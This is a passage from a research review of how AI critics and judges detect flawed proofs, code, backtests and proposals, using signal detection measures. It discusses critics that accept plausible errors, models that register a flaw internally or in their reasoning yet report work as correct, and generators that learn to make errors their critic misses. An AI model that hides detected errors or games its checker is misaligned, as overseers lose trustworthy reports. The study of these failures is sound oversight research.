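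Without the discussion and the confidence filter, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely above chance. On the final 92 pairs, estimated agreement was 77%, based on sampling a separate score for each proposal from researchers who had not taken part in the discussion behind the label. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Claude Fable 5 did best among the models, choosing the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, the expected score for guessing. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so even Fable 5's result is only weak evidence of skill. Baig and colleagues warn that so few pairs make it difficult to compare the models, but they think future models could match the researchers.

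Picking the proposal that researchers preferred is a different task from finding an error. The preferred proposal may contain several mistakes and the other none. Because the researchers' preference counts as the correct answer, a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

The signal detection analysis also changes. A critic that must choose one of two proposals can't be lenient by passing both, so there is no false-alarm rate to measure, and the main remaining bias is a preference for whichever proposal comes first or second. Without that preference, d' is √2 · z(share correct), which is about 0.36 for Fable 5 and 1.04 for the researchers. These values measure how far apart the preferred and less preferred proposals look, so they aren't comparable with a d' for flawed and correct proofs.

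TASTE also provides little evidence about nearly correct work, since the team kept only pairs where researchers saw a clear difference. Closer pairs would make the test harder, but researchers would also agree less often, and at some point there would be no reliable answer to test the models against.

Some of the low scores may come from how the team ran the test. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The reader questioned whether the researchers or the model had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two proposals for the same question put too much weight on how closely each one answers it. On 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached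 69%.

Models do far better when they can test their ideas with experiments. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert to reach the same score. It could run an experiment, see that an idea had failed and try another. A model judging proposals in TASTE gets no such feedback, and neither does a critic that must decide from the text alone whether finished work is sound.

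## Why do critics accept plausible mistakes?

Critics accept some flawed outputs because they treat a fatal gap as minor, and others because they lack the knowledge needed to spot the error. Mistakes in the critic's own solution also contribute, as does the scarcity of surface-level errors in strong generators' work. Some researchers have proposed that critics recognize errors internally without reporting them. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the most impressive result involves predicting the critic's verdict, not whether the verdict is right.

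### Forgiving a gap that nobody can fill

Most proofs leave out some steps. When a claim has no justification, the grader has to decide whether the writer could have supplied one. If so, the omission is minor, but if the claim is false, everything that depends on it is left without support. A critic that fills in the missing step itself, or assumes that someone could, will treat a false claim as a minor omission.

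Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, found that even a fairly accurate grader gave some proofs too much credit. They collected 435 proofs of competition problems by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and experts scored each one from 0 to 7. Their best grader, ProofGrader, gave o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, ran it five times, and took the median score. It scored 10.8% of the proofs more than a point above the experts' score and 12.2% more than a point below.

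The team then read 50 of ProofGrader's failures. In some, the grader flagged a weak point but treated it as minor when much of the proof depended on it. For example, a proof by DeepSeek-R1 relied on the claim that a certain function is never negative. The function does take negative values, so the whole argument fails, but the grader treated the claim as only lacking justification. In other cases, the grader showed no sign of having detected a problem. It gave high scores to proofs that followed the marking scheme's layout but relied on a false central claim, and to a proof by Gemini that set up an elaborate framework without checking that the conditions for using it were met.

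Without the reference solution and marking scheme, o3 became worse at distinguishing weak proofs from strong ones. It over-scored weak proofs (0 to 2 points) by an average of 1.7 points, but gave strong proofs (5 to 7 points) 0.8 points less than the grader that had these materials. Greater leniency alone would have raised all the scores. o3 did also become somewhat more lenient, since its average score was about 0.9 points above the experts'.

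One of o3's proofs of a 2022 Putnam problem got 7 points when graded without the materials. It got 1 point when graded with them, because a key inequality in the proof fails for some values. Sixteen of the 20 largest disagreements of this kind involved a polished proof with a fundamental logical error.

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, tested seven judges on university-level proofs. Experts graded five models' solutions to 272 problems on a scale from 0 to 1, and a proof passed if it scored at least 0.9. The judges graded the same proofs with a rubric for each problem. If a flawed proof is one that the experts did not pass, the published pass rates and error rates are enough to work out d' and c. (The false-alarm rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick follow from their overall pass rates.)

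| Judge | Flawed proofs flagged | Correct proofs flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 62% | 9% | 1.67 | +0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 12% | 1.42 | +0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25% | 2% | 1.30 | +1.32 |

Llama 4 Maverick accepted three-quarters of the flawed proofs, but more than half of its gap with GPT-5.2 Pro comes from leniency. The equal-variance formula predicts that it would have caught about 48% of the flawed proofs if it had flagged 9% of the correct ones, as GPT-5.2 Pro did. Llama 4 Maverick also tended to score proofs with more mathematical typesetting higher, although the correlation was weak (0.16). GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

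The most striking failures involve proofs of false statements. One algebra problem asked for such a proof, and the solvers invented facts to produce one. These included the false claim that the polynomials in two variables over a field form a principal ideal domain, a type of ring in which a single element generates each ideal. The experts gave these proofs 0, while nearly every judge gave them 0.9.

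However, the judges may not have been repairing the argument. They may instead have trusted the problem statement, since "prove that" implies that the statement is true, and a rubric for a full-credit proof may imply it again. Judges also sometimes penalized correct work because it contradicted a false problem statement. When some solvers used a valid counterexample to refute the false half of a statement about minimum spanning trees, DeepSeek-V3 deducted points because they had not proved what the problem asked. Asking the judge separately whether the statement is true, before showing it any proof, would help distinguish deference from repair.

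The judges' explanations can't establish why they accepted mistakes, because Gonzalez and colleagues had each judge give its score first and justify it afterwards. A justification that praises the logic may only be a defense of the score already given. A better test of whether critics repair flawed outputs by filling in missing steps would have the critic list those steps before giving a verdict. If the critic lists the fatal gap and still accepts the output, it noticed the gap but didn't treat it as fatal.

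Some of the apparent leniency reflects partial credit rather than missed errors. On an analysis problem, GPT-5.2 Pro correctly explained that the solver's function did not meet the problem's requirements, but still gave the solution 0.5. This counts as a hit in the table because 0.5 is not a pass. The experts were not always strict either. On a problem about a Venn diagram that a known theorem rules out, Llama 4 Maverick gave an impossible construction a score of 0.9, but one expert gave another attempt 0.75 despite writing "The solution is wrong" about it.

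### Recognizing an error without reporting it

Some of the models that Yang and Wang tested described a flaw in an engineering problem and then reported "solved" anyway. Other critics might detect an error without mentioning it, so several teams have looked for signs of detection inside the models.

Kumaran and colleagues examined Gemma 3 27B while it checked its own trivia answers. The prompt contained the question, the answer, a line break and then the request for a verdict. For each token, every layer of Gemma produces 5,376 numbers, called activations. Later tokens cannot influence the activations at earlier ones, so any evaluation of the answer in the activations at the line break was computed from the question and answer, before the request.

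A probe is a simple statistical model that makes a prediction from a weighted sum of another model's activations. The team trained one to predict whether Gemma would call an answer correct, and tested it on answers outside its training data. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the probe achieved an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.958 in separating those Gemma flagged from those it accepted. The best prediction from outward signs, such as Gemma's stated confidence, reached 0.715.

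The probe learned to predict Gemma's verdict rather than whether the answer is correct, so when Gemma accepts a wrong answer, a good probe predicts that it will. The result therefore shows that the verdict is largely settled by the line break, and that the errors Gemma accepts differ internally from the ones it flags. It doesn't show that Gemma detects nearly all of its errors. If anything, it suggests that most of the accepted errors also resemble correct answers internally.

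To find unreported knowledge, researchers would have to train a probe on whether answers are correct and then test it only on answers that the critic accepted. If the probe could separate wrong answers from right ones, the critic would have information that its verdict leaves out. The study contains a hint of this. When Gemma answered the questions a second time, it changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just accepted, but it rarely changed correct ones. However, its second answers were longer and often included some reasoning, so it may have discovered these errors only while answering again.

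Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it, so the team ran a patching test:

1. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages taken from other answers, so that Gemma could no longer tell what it was checking. Its d' fell from 1.17 to 0.09.
2. They restored the original activations at a single token in a single layer and measured d' again. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised d' to 0.89, which recovers about three-quarters of the loss.

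The evaluation at the line break is therefore enough to determine much of the verdict. But it isn't necessary. Erasing it alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. At two later positions, a probe could predict the verdict from the activations, but restoring them had no effect, so Gemma didn't use the information there.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes to detect whether an error was actually present. They gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a number one too high. The probes distinguished contexts with an error from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model setups. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 even on types of error missing from the training data. Yet the four setups without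 extended reasoning never hedged in 258 runs each.

However, these models were working on the next step and had not been asked to look for errors. A model that doesn't mention an error while solving a problem might still flag it when asked whether the work is correct. The wrong values also differ from the right ones in their digits, length and units, so a probe might detect those differences even if the model hasn't recognized a mistake.

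The probes' scores also predicted whether an error would spoil the final answer no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. When a probe detected an error, the researchers had the model redo the previous step, but this made correct answers wrong nearly as often as it corrected wrong ones. Goel and colleagues claim only that the information is present, not that it affects what the models write.

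Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the working of reasoning models. On grade-school problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their working but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of runs. When their working on the same benchmark went wrong without a planted error, the final answer was right only about 7% to 11% of the time.

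Part of that difference must come from difficulty, since models make their own mistakes mostly on problems they find hard. Even so, silent recovery from planted errors is poor evidence that a model recognizes its own errors.

The team then tried to strengthen this ability. They averaged the activations during final answers that had recovered from a planted error, and subtracted the average from ordinary runs that were correct throughout. They called the difference the critique vector, v. While a model checks a solution, adding the vector changes the activations h in one layer to:

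h + αv

A positive α should make the model more critical and a negative α less so. With α = 1, the models' accuracy at locating errors in ProcessBench rose by 5%, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a set of varied reasoning tasks rose from 52% to 56%. Negative values of α lowered accuracy. In one example, the largest model accepted a solution that gave 7 + 2 + 20 as 30, but with the vector it identified the correct sum as 29.

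But Qwen3-4B also rejected more correct solutions. Phan and colleagues call this drop in accuracy insignificant, and the overall score still improved. Yet the gain in detection was also small. The rise from 52% to 56% adds only 0.10 to z(H). If Qwen3-4B had been rejecting 10% of correct solutions before, a rise to 12% would leave d' unchanged. This calculation is rough because the model had to name the wrong step, not just give a verdict. The vector may therefore do little more than move the criterion. To show otherwise, researchers would have to compare it with an ordinary instruction to be stricter, at the same false-alarm rate.

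### Sharing the generator's blind spots

A critic that has learned the same false fact as the generator will find the generator's mistake convincing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this overlap by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, which suggests that errors converge as models improve.

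*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that a study of more than 350 models found that, on some benchmarks, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. Some of the excess may come from wrong answers so close to correct that any capable model would be prone to choose them.

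A critic that solves the problem and compares answers will miss any error it shares with the generator, which limits its hit rate. Suppose the critic is wrong on half of the questions the generator gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those. It will accept 30% of the generator's wrong answers, however carefully it compares them.

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how often AI judges miss the same errors. They took true claims from a fact-checking dataset and changed a number or a name in each. Three small judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) then decided whether each claim was true. The average correlation between two judges' misses was 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. Compared with what would happen if their errors were independent, all three judges accepted the same false claim 3.1 times as often for numbers and 18.1 times as often for names.

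Those multiples look very different, even though the correlations are almost equal, because they depend on how often each judge misses an error. Three independent judges that each miss 50% of errors will all miss the same one 12.5% of the time, but if each misses 20%, that falls to 0.8%. The same amount of overlap is a much larger multiple of 0.8% than of 12.5%.

When the judges received a trusted reference text with each claim, they never all accepted the same false claim. This suggests that they lacked knowledge and were not simply inclined to accept whatever they read. Comparing a claim with a reference is easier, especially when the two differ by a single word, but the result also held for scientific claims whose references were not near-copies.

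Voting doesn't catch errors like these when the other judges are mistaken too. Asking for a second opinion only when judges disagree doesn't help, since judges who all make the same mistake don't disagree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that all nine judges on a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

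Shared ignorance does not explain all of this overlap. About half of the judges' mistaken labels on those 51 items marked two sentences as contradictory when most human annotators did not. Judges with the same bias toward one label will make many of the same errors, even if each has the knowledge to avoid them.

Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a decision model called Jev was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. However, some of the answer keys may be wrong, since such different judges disagreed with them so consistently.

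These results concern overlap between judges, but evidence that a critic is especially likely to miss errors made by its own model is mixed. Ma and colleagues compared three graders on proofs by the same three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro over-scored its own proofs by 1.42 points and slightly under-scored o3's, a difference of about 1.5 points. The other two graders also favored Gemini's proofs over o3's, by about 0.7 points, so roughly half of Gemini's apparent favoritism reflects something about its proofs that also misleads other graders. o3 graded its own proofs too harshly. After adjusting for proof quality and each judge's strictness, Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no preference for work by the same model family, between −0.014 and +0.033 on a 0-to-1 scale.

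### Which causes lower discrimination and which move the criterion?

Accepting unexplained steps mostly reflects a critic's criterion, its threshold for reporting an error. A lenient critic accepts these steps in correct proofs as well as flawed ones, so both hits and false alarms fall. Stricter instructions could reverse that. But if the critic can't tell which gaps can be filled, its discrimination is low, and it needs more information, such as a reference solution.

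When a critic recognizes an error but doesn't report it, its criterion may be too high or its measured d' too low. The criterion is too high if the critic demands more evidence before flagging the error. If the critic doesn't use what it recognized in its verdict, the measured d' is lower than it could achieve, and a different way of reporting may raise it. Claude Opus 4.8's d' more than doubled on the engineering problems when the answer format included the type of defect.

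Shared blind spots lower the critic's discrimination, and changing its threshold cannot fix this. Suppose 30% of a generator's errors are blind spots that the critic cannot distinguish from correct work (d' = 0), while the other 70% are fairly easy to detect (d' = 2.5). The table shows the effect of making the critic stricter.

| False-alarm rate | Visible errors flagged | Blind-spot errors flagged | All errors flagged | Overall d' |
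|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 2% | 48% | 1.99 |
| 10% | 89% | 10% | 65% | 1.67 |
| 30% | 98% | 30% | 77% | 1.27 |

Raising the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30% increases the overall hit rate by 12 percentage points. About half of that gain comes from blind-spot errors, which the critic flags no more often than it flags correct work.

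## Does making a critic stricter help it tell flawed work from sound work?

Making a critic stricter usually doesn't help it tell flawed work from sound work, because it flags more of both. Critics get better at telling the two apart when they know which kinds of error to look for, reason before giving a verdict, or have more information about the work.

A critic's catch rate can be misleading on its own. When Mahmud tested critics on hardware designs, GPT-4.1 labelled 98.2% of the buggy designs as buggy and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 96.5%, but GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct designs, compared with 1.8% for Haiku 5.5. Haiku 5.5 was therefore much better at telling buggy designs from correct ones, with a d' of about 3.9, compared with about 1.9 for GPT-4.1.

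### Telling a critic what to look for

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in step-by-step explanations of moral judgments. Each explanation discussed a scene, shown in an image and a short text, and reached a verdict on whether someone had acted acceptably. To create an omission, they deleted a sentence the verdict depended on and edited the text to hide the gap. They added contradictions or made-up details to other explanations, and kept some without planted errors for comparison.

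They then compared three prompts for an AI critic. In the generic prompt, they asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. In the taxonomy prompt, they defined the three types of error and asked which, if any, was present. In the omission prompt, they also told the critic to check whether a necessary premise was missing.

| Prompt | Omissions flagged | Clean explanations flagged | d' | c |
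|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31% | 20% | 0.35 | +0.67 |
| Taxonomy | 79% | 20% | 1.65 | +0.02 |
| Omission | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

With the taxonomy prompt, the critic caught more than twice as many omissions without flagging more clean explanations, so the gain came from better discrimination. The omission prompt had the highest catch rate, but it also led the critic to flag half of the clean explanations. Had the critic used the taxonomy prompt with a threshold low enough to flag that many, it would have caught about 95% of the omissions, according to the equal-variance formula.

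The omission prompt also made the critic worse at catching other errors. Compared with the taxonomy prompt, its hit rate fell from 98% to 82% on contradictions and from 99% to 80% on invented details, while false alarms rose. A lower threshold for flagging errors can't explain this, because it wouldn't reduce the hit rate. Park and colleagues suspect that the critic applied the "omission" label too widely, so it may have detected some of these errors but mislabeled them.

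Park and colleagues don't report how many explanations the rates in the table are based on. If there were 100 of each kind, the rise in d' from 0.35 to 1.65 would be much too large to attribute to chance, but the drop from 1.65 to 1.28 could be due to chance. The taxonomy prompt may also have had an advantage. When the researchers prepared the explanations, an AI judge checked each one against the same three error types, and they redid any planted error that the judge failed to confirm.

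Repeating the generic question is no substitute for asking a better one. In a separate check of 50 omissions, with five calls on each, the critic caught only 42% of them even once. The taxonomy prompt does better, but only on errors that the taxonomy includes.

In the same study, human participants caught more omissions when an explanation reached the wrong verdict, but they also flagged more clean explanations. They flagged 31% of omissions and 4% of clean explanations when the verdict was right, and 48% and 27% when it was wrong. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured by d', fell from about 1.3 to 0.6. The wrong verdict seems to have made them distrust the reasoning whether or not it had a gap.

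*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from naming the possible errors. A backtest tests a trading strategy on past data, and it can mislead if, for example, the strategy uses tomorrow's price to decide today's trade. The researchers wrote 48 flawed backtests and paired each with a clean copy that differed in one detail of method. The table shows what DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged when it read them as code.

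| Prompt | Flawed backtests flagged | Clean copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No list of flaws | 35 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| List of eight flaws | 48 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| List, plus a warning that clean backtests are common | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

Without the list, DeepSeek accused nearly every clean strategy, often by citing a legitimate safeguard as the flaw. In one case it complained about data leaking between two periods and pointed to the line that kept them apart. The list improved both rates, which a threshold shift can't do. (Scoring may exaggerate the improvement. If the critic had to name the right flaw to score a hit, then some of the 13 misses were wrong accusations, not silence.)

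Warning DeepSeek that clean backtests are common, which is the opposite of telling it to be strict, removed the remaining false alarms without making it miss any flaw it had caught before. However, the warning may only have raised its threshold for flagging. Once DeepSeek had the list, the flaws were so easy to recognize that it could flag less without missing any.

Ulesov and colleagues also varied DeepSeek's role in the prompt. As an "auditor", it caught every flaw and flagged none of the clean copies. As a "skeptical reviewer", it flagged five clean copies, and as a "risk manager", it flagged six and missed two of the flawed backtests. The other two roles could not have improved on the auditor's hit rate here. They might catch more of the harder errors, but that gain would have to be weighed against their additional false alarms.

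*Represented but misread* (2026) gives more general evidence that wording mostly shifts the criterion (c) rather than sensitivity (d'). Changing the order of the answer options shifted c by an average of 0.78 and d' by 0.16. Adding a sentence about the base rate shifted c by 0.42 and d' by 0.13. The changes in d' had no consistent direction. A critic's bias therefore depends on its prompt as well as on the model, so two teams using the same model with different prompts can measure very different false-alarm rates.

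### A detailed account of the work can make a critic suspicious

A critic can become stricter without being told to. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen and colleagues had five models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct recommendation and a flawed one that broke exactly one requirement, such as staying within a budget. The models also saw excerpts from customer reviews.

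The researchers varied what the critics were told about how the recommending model had reached each recommendation. Every critic judged each recommendation with no explanation, with a four-step summary, with a walk through every requirement, and with a more elaborate version that added a claim to have rechecked one requirement. For flawed recommendations, this was the requirement the restaurant failed to meet, so the claim was false. The analysis covered 4,551 judgments.

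A confident account did not lead critics to approve bad work. The average hit rate was 99.3% with no account and 100% with the most elaborate one, and in 98% of hits the critic named the requirement the recommendation had broken. But the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 53% to 75% for MiniMax M2.5 and from 37% to 58% for Gemma 3 27B. It rose less for two Claude Opus models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

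The critic was always shown the review that exposed the broken requirement, so the study did not test concealed errors. Its results therefore don't show that critics would resist a persuasive account of a subtle error. An account that claims to have checked everything might well be more persuasive when the contrary evidence is hard to find.

The near-perfect hit rates also make d' hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues conclude that the criterion moved without a loss of discrimination, and d' calculated from all five critics' rates stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. For Qwen3-Next-80B alone, however, the published figures imply that d' fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. They also imply that this critic rejected every flawed recommendation both times, so its measured hit rate could not rise. If d' had stayed at 2.2, its true hit rate would have risen to 99.995%, but a test of this size could not have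 detected the increase. The data for this critic are therefore compatible with either a pure change of criterion or a large loss of discrimination.

Much of the suspicion arose because the excerpts did not say which restaurant they described. About 60% of the reasons critics gave for rejecting correct recommendations mentioned this. When the researchers labelled each excerpt with its restaurant, the critics stopped making that complaint, and Qwen3-Next-80B's false-alarm rate with the most elaborate account fell from 96% to 65%. Three of the five critics still became more suspicious as the account grew longer. Some counted a requirement as failed when no review confirmed that the restaurant met it.

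In a batch of 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, moving from no account to the detailed walk-through would avoid about seven misses and add about 105 false alarms. The extra strictness is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

### When a critic flags too little

Lowering the threshold makes more sense for critics that almost never raise a false alarm. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave 11 models requests for recommendations, some with a flawed premise. One request was for a book with a font size above 12 points, when the catalog didn't list font sizes. The flaws are in the requests rather than in another model's work, and nobody asked the models to look for them. But *RPCBench* pairs flawed requests with clean ones, so we can apply the same analysis.

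On 400 pairs, the models together flagged 2,176 of 4,400 flawed requests (49.45%) and 24 of 4,400 clean ones (0.55%). They distinguished flawed requests from clean ones fairly well (d' of about 2.5) but were very lenient (c of about +1.3). If the equal-variance formula holds, a stricter threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise the hit rate to about 81%, and one with a 10% false-alarm rate would raise it to about 89%.

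The models' reasoning also suggests that many misses are recoverable. The researchers could examine the reasoning of seven models. In 27% of the cases where the reasoning identified the flaw, the final answer left it out. These cases make up about half of the flaws that the seven models failed to report. But *RPCBench* doesn't report how often the reasoning raises unfounded doubts about clean requests, so we don't know how many false alarms models would produce if they reported every doubt in their reasoning.

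The estimates of 81% and 89% are rough because they treat 11 models and ten types of flaw as one critic facing one kind of error. The best model flagged 60% of flawed requests and the worst flagged 19%. Across the full benchmark, models flagged 77% of requests that depended on unavailable information but 10% of requests that were too vague. If both groups have the pooled false-alarm rate, allowing 10% false alarms would raise the share flagged to about 98% for unavailable information but only 49% for vague requests.

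The prediction also extrapolates from a very low false-alarm rate, so it depends heavily on the assumed shapes of the two distributions. If flawed requests vary more than clean ones, with a slope of 0.6 on the plot of z(H) against z(F), allowing 10% false alarms would raise the hit rate to 77% instead of 89%. It would be better to ask the models for a suspicion score and measure the hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds.

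Some of the vague requests may not need flagging. In one, a customer asks which of two weight benches can support "my weight and the plates I'm using". One bench has a listed limit of 600 pounds, and the other has no listed limit. *RPCBench* treats asking how much weight the customer means as the right response, but many shop assistants would recommend the 600-pound bench. A lower threshold would make models ask more questions like this, and some customers would find that annoying.

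### How CriticGPT traded missed bugs against invented ones

OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues described in 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. It was an early attempt to train a critic specifically for realistic code, and it ran into the same trade-off. The developers trained it in four steps:

1. Contractors edited model-written programs to add subtle bugs and wrote down what each bug was. They could run an existing critic and were supposed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
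2. The contractors ranked several critiques of each edited program, including one made from their own description of the bugs.
3. A reward model learned to predict the contractors' ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Planting bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for when they judged a critique. They disagreed more about which critique was better when no bug had been planted, and critics trained only on unedited programs did much worse.

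The team tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural ones made by ChatGPT. The planted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average. The natural bugs were more realistic but easier, since a contractor had already caught each one. Neither set therefore shows how often CriticGPT catches natural bugs that people overlook. CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors did, and on natural bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

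The longer a critique was, the more likely it was to mention the real bug, and also to include trivial complaints or bugs that did not exist. The developers could control this balance. At the time of use, a search procedure considered 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticized

A larger bonus produced longer critiques that caught more real bugs but also invented more, much like lowering the threshold for reporting a bug. Training did more than shift that threshold, since CriticGPT without the search caught more of the natural bugs and made fewer spurious claims than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training.

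We can't calculate d' for CriticGPT because the researchers did not report how often it objected to entirely correct programs. They counted invented bugs in critiques of programs that also had real bugs.

Teams of people and CriticGPT balanced completeness against false alarms better than the models did alone. Contractors who started from a CriticGPT draft wrote more complete critiques of natural bugs than unaided contractors. Their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. They still had more of these than critiques by people working alone. Contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added new ones, so they helped mainly by filtering out false alarms.

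### What later code reviewers have shown

The OpenAI code reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues described in 2025 has the same trade-off, and users can adjust it with plain-language instructions. When told to report only the most serious and certain problems, the reviewer raised fewer false alarms but missed more bugs. Telling it to report everything it found had the opposite effect. Letting it see the whole repository and run code reduced both kinds of error, and so did task-specific training.

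Trębacz and colleagues also give a formula for the expected value of a comment. If P is the chance that the comment is right, S is what catching the bug saves, V is the cost of having a person check the comment and A is the damage from a false alarm, the value is P · S − V − (1 − P) · A. The reviewer should therefore post a comment when:

P > (V + A)/(S + A)

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing five minutes. The reviewer should then post any comment with at least a 23% chance of being right. If no person has to check the comment, as when a critic supplies rewards in training, the threshold drops to 8%.

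Asking a reviewer to explain itself can also make it stricter. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) compared asking only for a verdict with also asking for an explanation, or for both an explanation and a fix. On one set of 533 pairs of correct and buggy Python programs, the longer prompts cut the number of buggy programs that GPT-4o accepted from 19 to zero, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. With the log-linear correction, d' fell from about 2.2 to 2.1, so almost all of the change was in the criterion.

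Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the comparison with six recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and found a smaller effect. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised false alarms from 10.6% to 16.0%, but the hit rate hardly changed (99.0% to 99.2%). Again, d' stayed about the same, at 3.6 without the request and 3.4 with it.

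Farrag also found that many of the "correct" programs were wrong. The original study's released code never ran the tests for the set of 533 pairs, and those pairs contained only 91 distinct correct programs. Farrag first removed programs that failed stronger tests, then found defects in another 79 that had passed them. With the labels corrected, the false alarm rate was only 3.7% when critics gave a verdict alone and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. These figures may be a little too low, because Farrag looked hardest for defects in programs that a critic had rejected. Defective programs that every critic accepted could still be in the correct set, where accepting them counts as the right answer.

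The explanations and fixes were useful even though they barely raised the hit rate. When the models rejected buggy code, 93% of their proposed fixes passed the tests (85% on the two sets with the strongest tests). Developers may tolerate a few more false alarms from a critic that also supplies working fixes.

Critics can also judge more accurately when they give their reasons before their verdict. The critics Mahmud tested normally gave the verdict first. In 15 responses, a model gave its verdict, worked through the design and reached the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4 approved a circuit and then wrote, "This is XOR. The spec asks for XNOR." Putting the reason first and asking for step-by-step checking fixed all 15. It also raised the accuracy of three weaker critics by 11 to 16 percentage points, mostly by reducing false alarms. Asking the same three to check step by step after giving a verdict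 did not help.

### What a report on a critic should contain

**Hits by error size and type.** Most of the code reviewers above caught at least 96% of the bugs in their tests, which leaves little room for a change in prompt to improve the result. Researchers should explain how they measure error size and give the hit rate at each size, including sizes at which the critic often fails. They should also give hits by type of error, which seemed to matter more than size for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Without a list of flaws to look for, it caught 12 of 16 obvious flaws in backtest code and 12 of 16 subtle ones, but it caught all six cases where a strategy used future prices and only one of six where a preprocessing step used the full data set.

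**False alarms on matched clean copies.** Ulesov and colleagues tested four models with a prompt that listed the flaws and warned that clean backtests are common. Three caught every flaw, but their false-alarm rates were 0%, 17% and 79%. Having no false alarms on 48 clean copies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean copies with no false alarms. Someone should also check all the clean copies for real errors, not only those the critic flagged.

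If the report claims that a new prompt made the critic better at telling flawed work from sound work, it should show how often the critic flagged each kind of work under the old and new prompts, using the same outputs. It should also print both prompts in full and, where possible, measure each at several thresholds. Usami and colleagues warned about their own strict prompt that similar values of d' at two settings don't prove that discrimination is unchanged.

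A flag on a flawed output should count as a full success only if the critic identifies what is wrong. Farrag used AI judges to check this and found that 99.5% of explanations identified the planted bug. To test the judges, Farrag gave them 30 genuine explanations and 30 rewritten to blame an unrelated line, and they classified all 60 correctly. The report should score any fix the critic proposes separately. When given the list and the warning, DeepSeek pointed to the right lines in all 48 flawed backtests but suggested the wrong kind of remedy for six of them.

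## How much does a critic help when most outputs are already correct?

As a generator improves, its critic has fewer errors to catch. If the critic also catches a smaller share of them, as Zhou and colleagues found, it may hardly change the quality of the work it accepts, and most of its flags will be false alarms. A developer who uses the critic's verdicts to measure the generator's accuracy can get a badly wrong estimate, and a generator trained on those verdicts can learn to make the errors the critic misses.

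### What a pass and a flag are worth

If a share r of a generator's outputs is flawed, then a share r · (1 − H) of all its outputs is flawed and passes the critic, and a share (1 − r) · (1 − F) is correct and passes. Bayes' rule converts these into the chance that an accepted output is flawed:

share of accepted outputs that are flawed = r(1 − H) / [r(1 − H) + (1 − r)(1 − F)]

The same reasoning applies to flags:

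share of flags that are right = rH / [rH + (1 − r)F]

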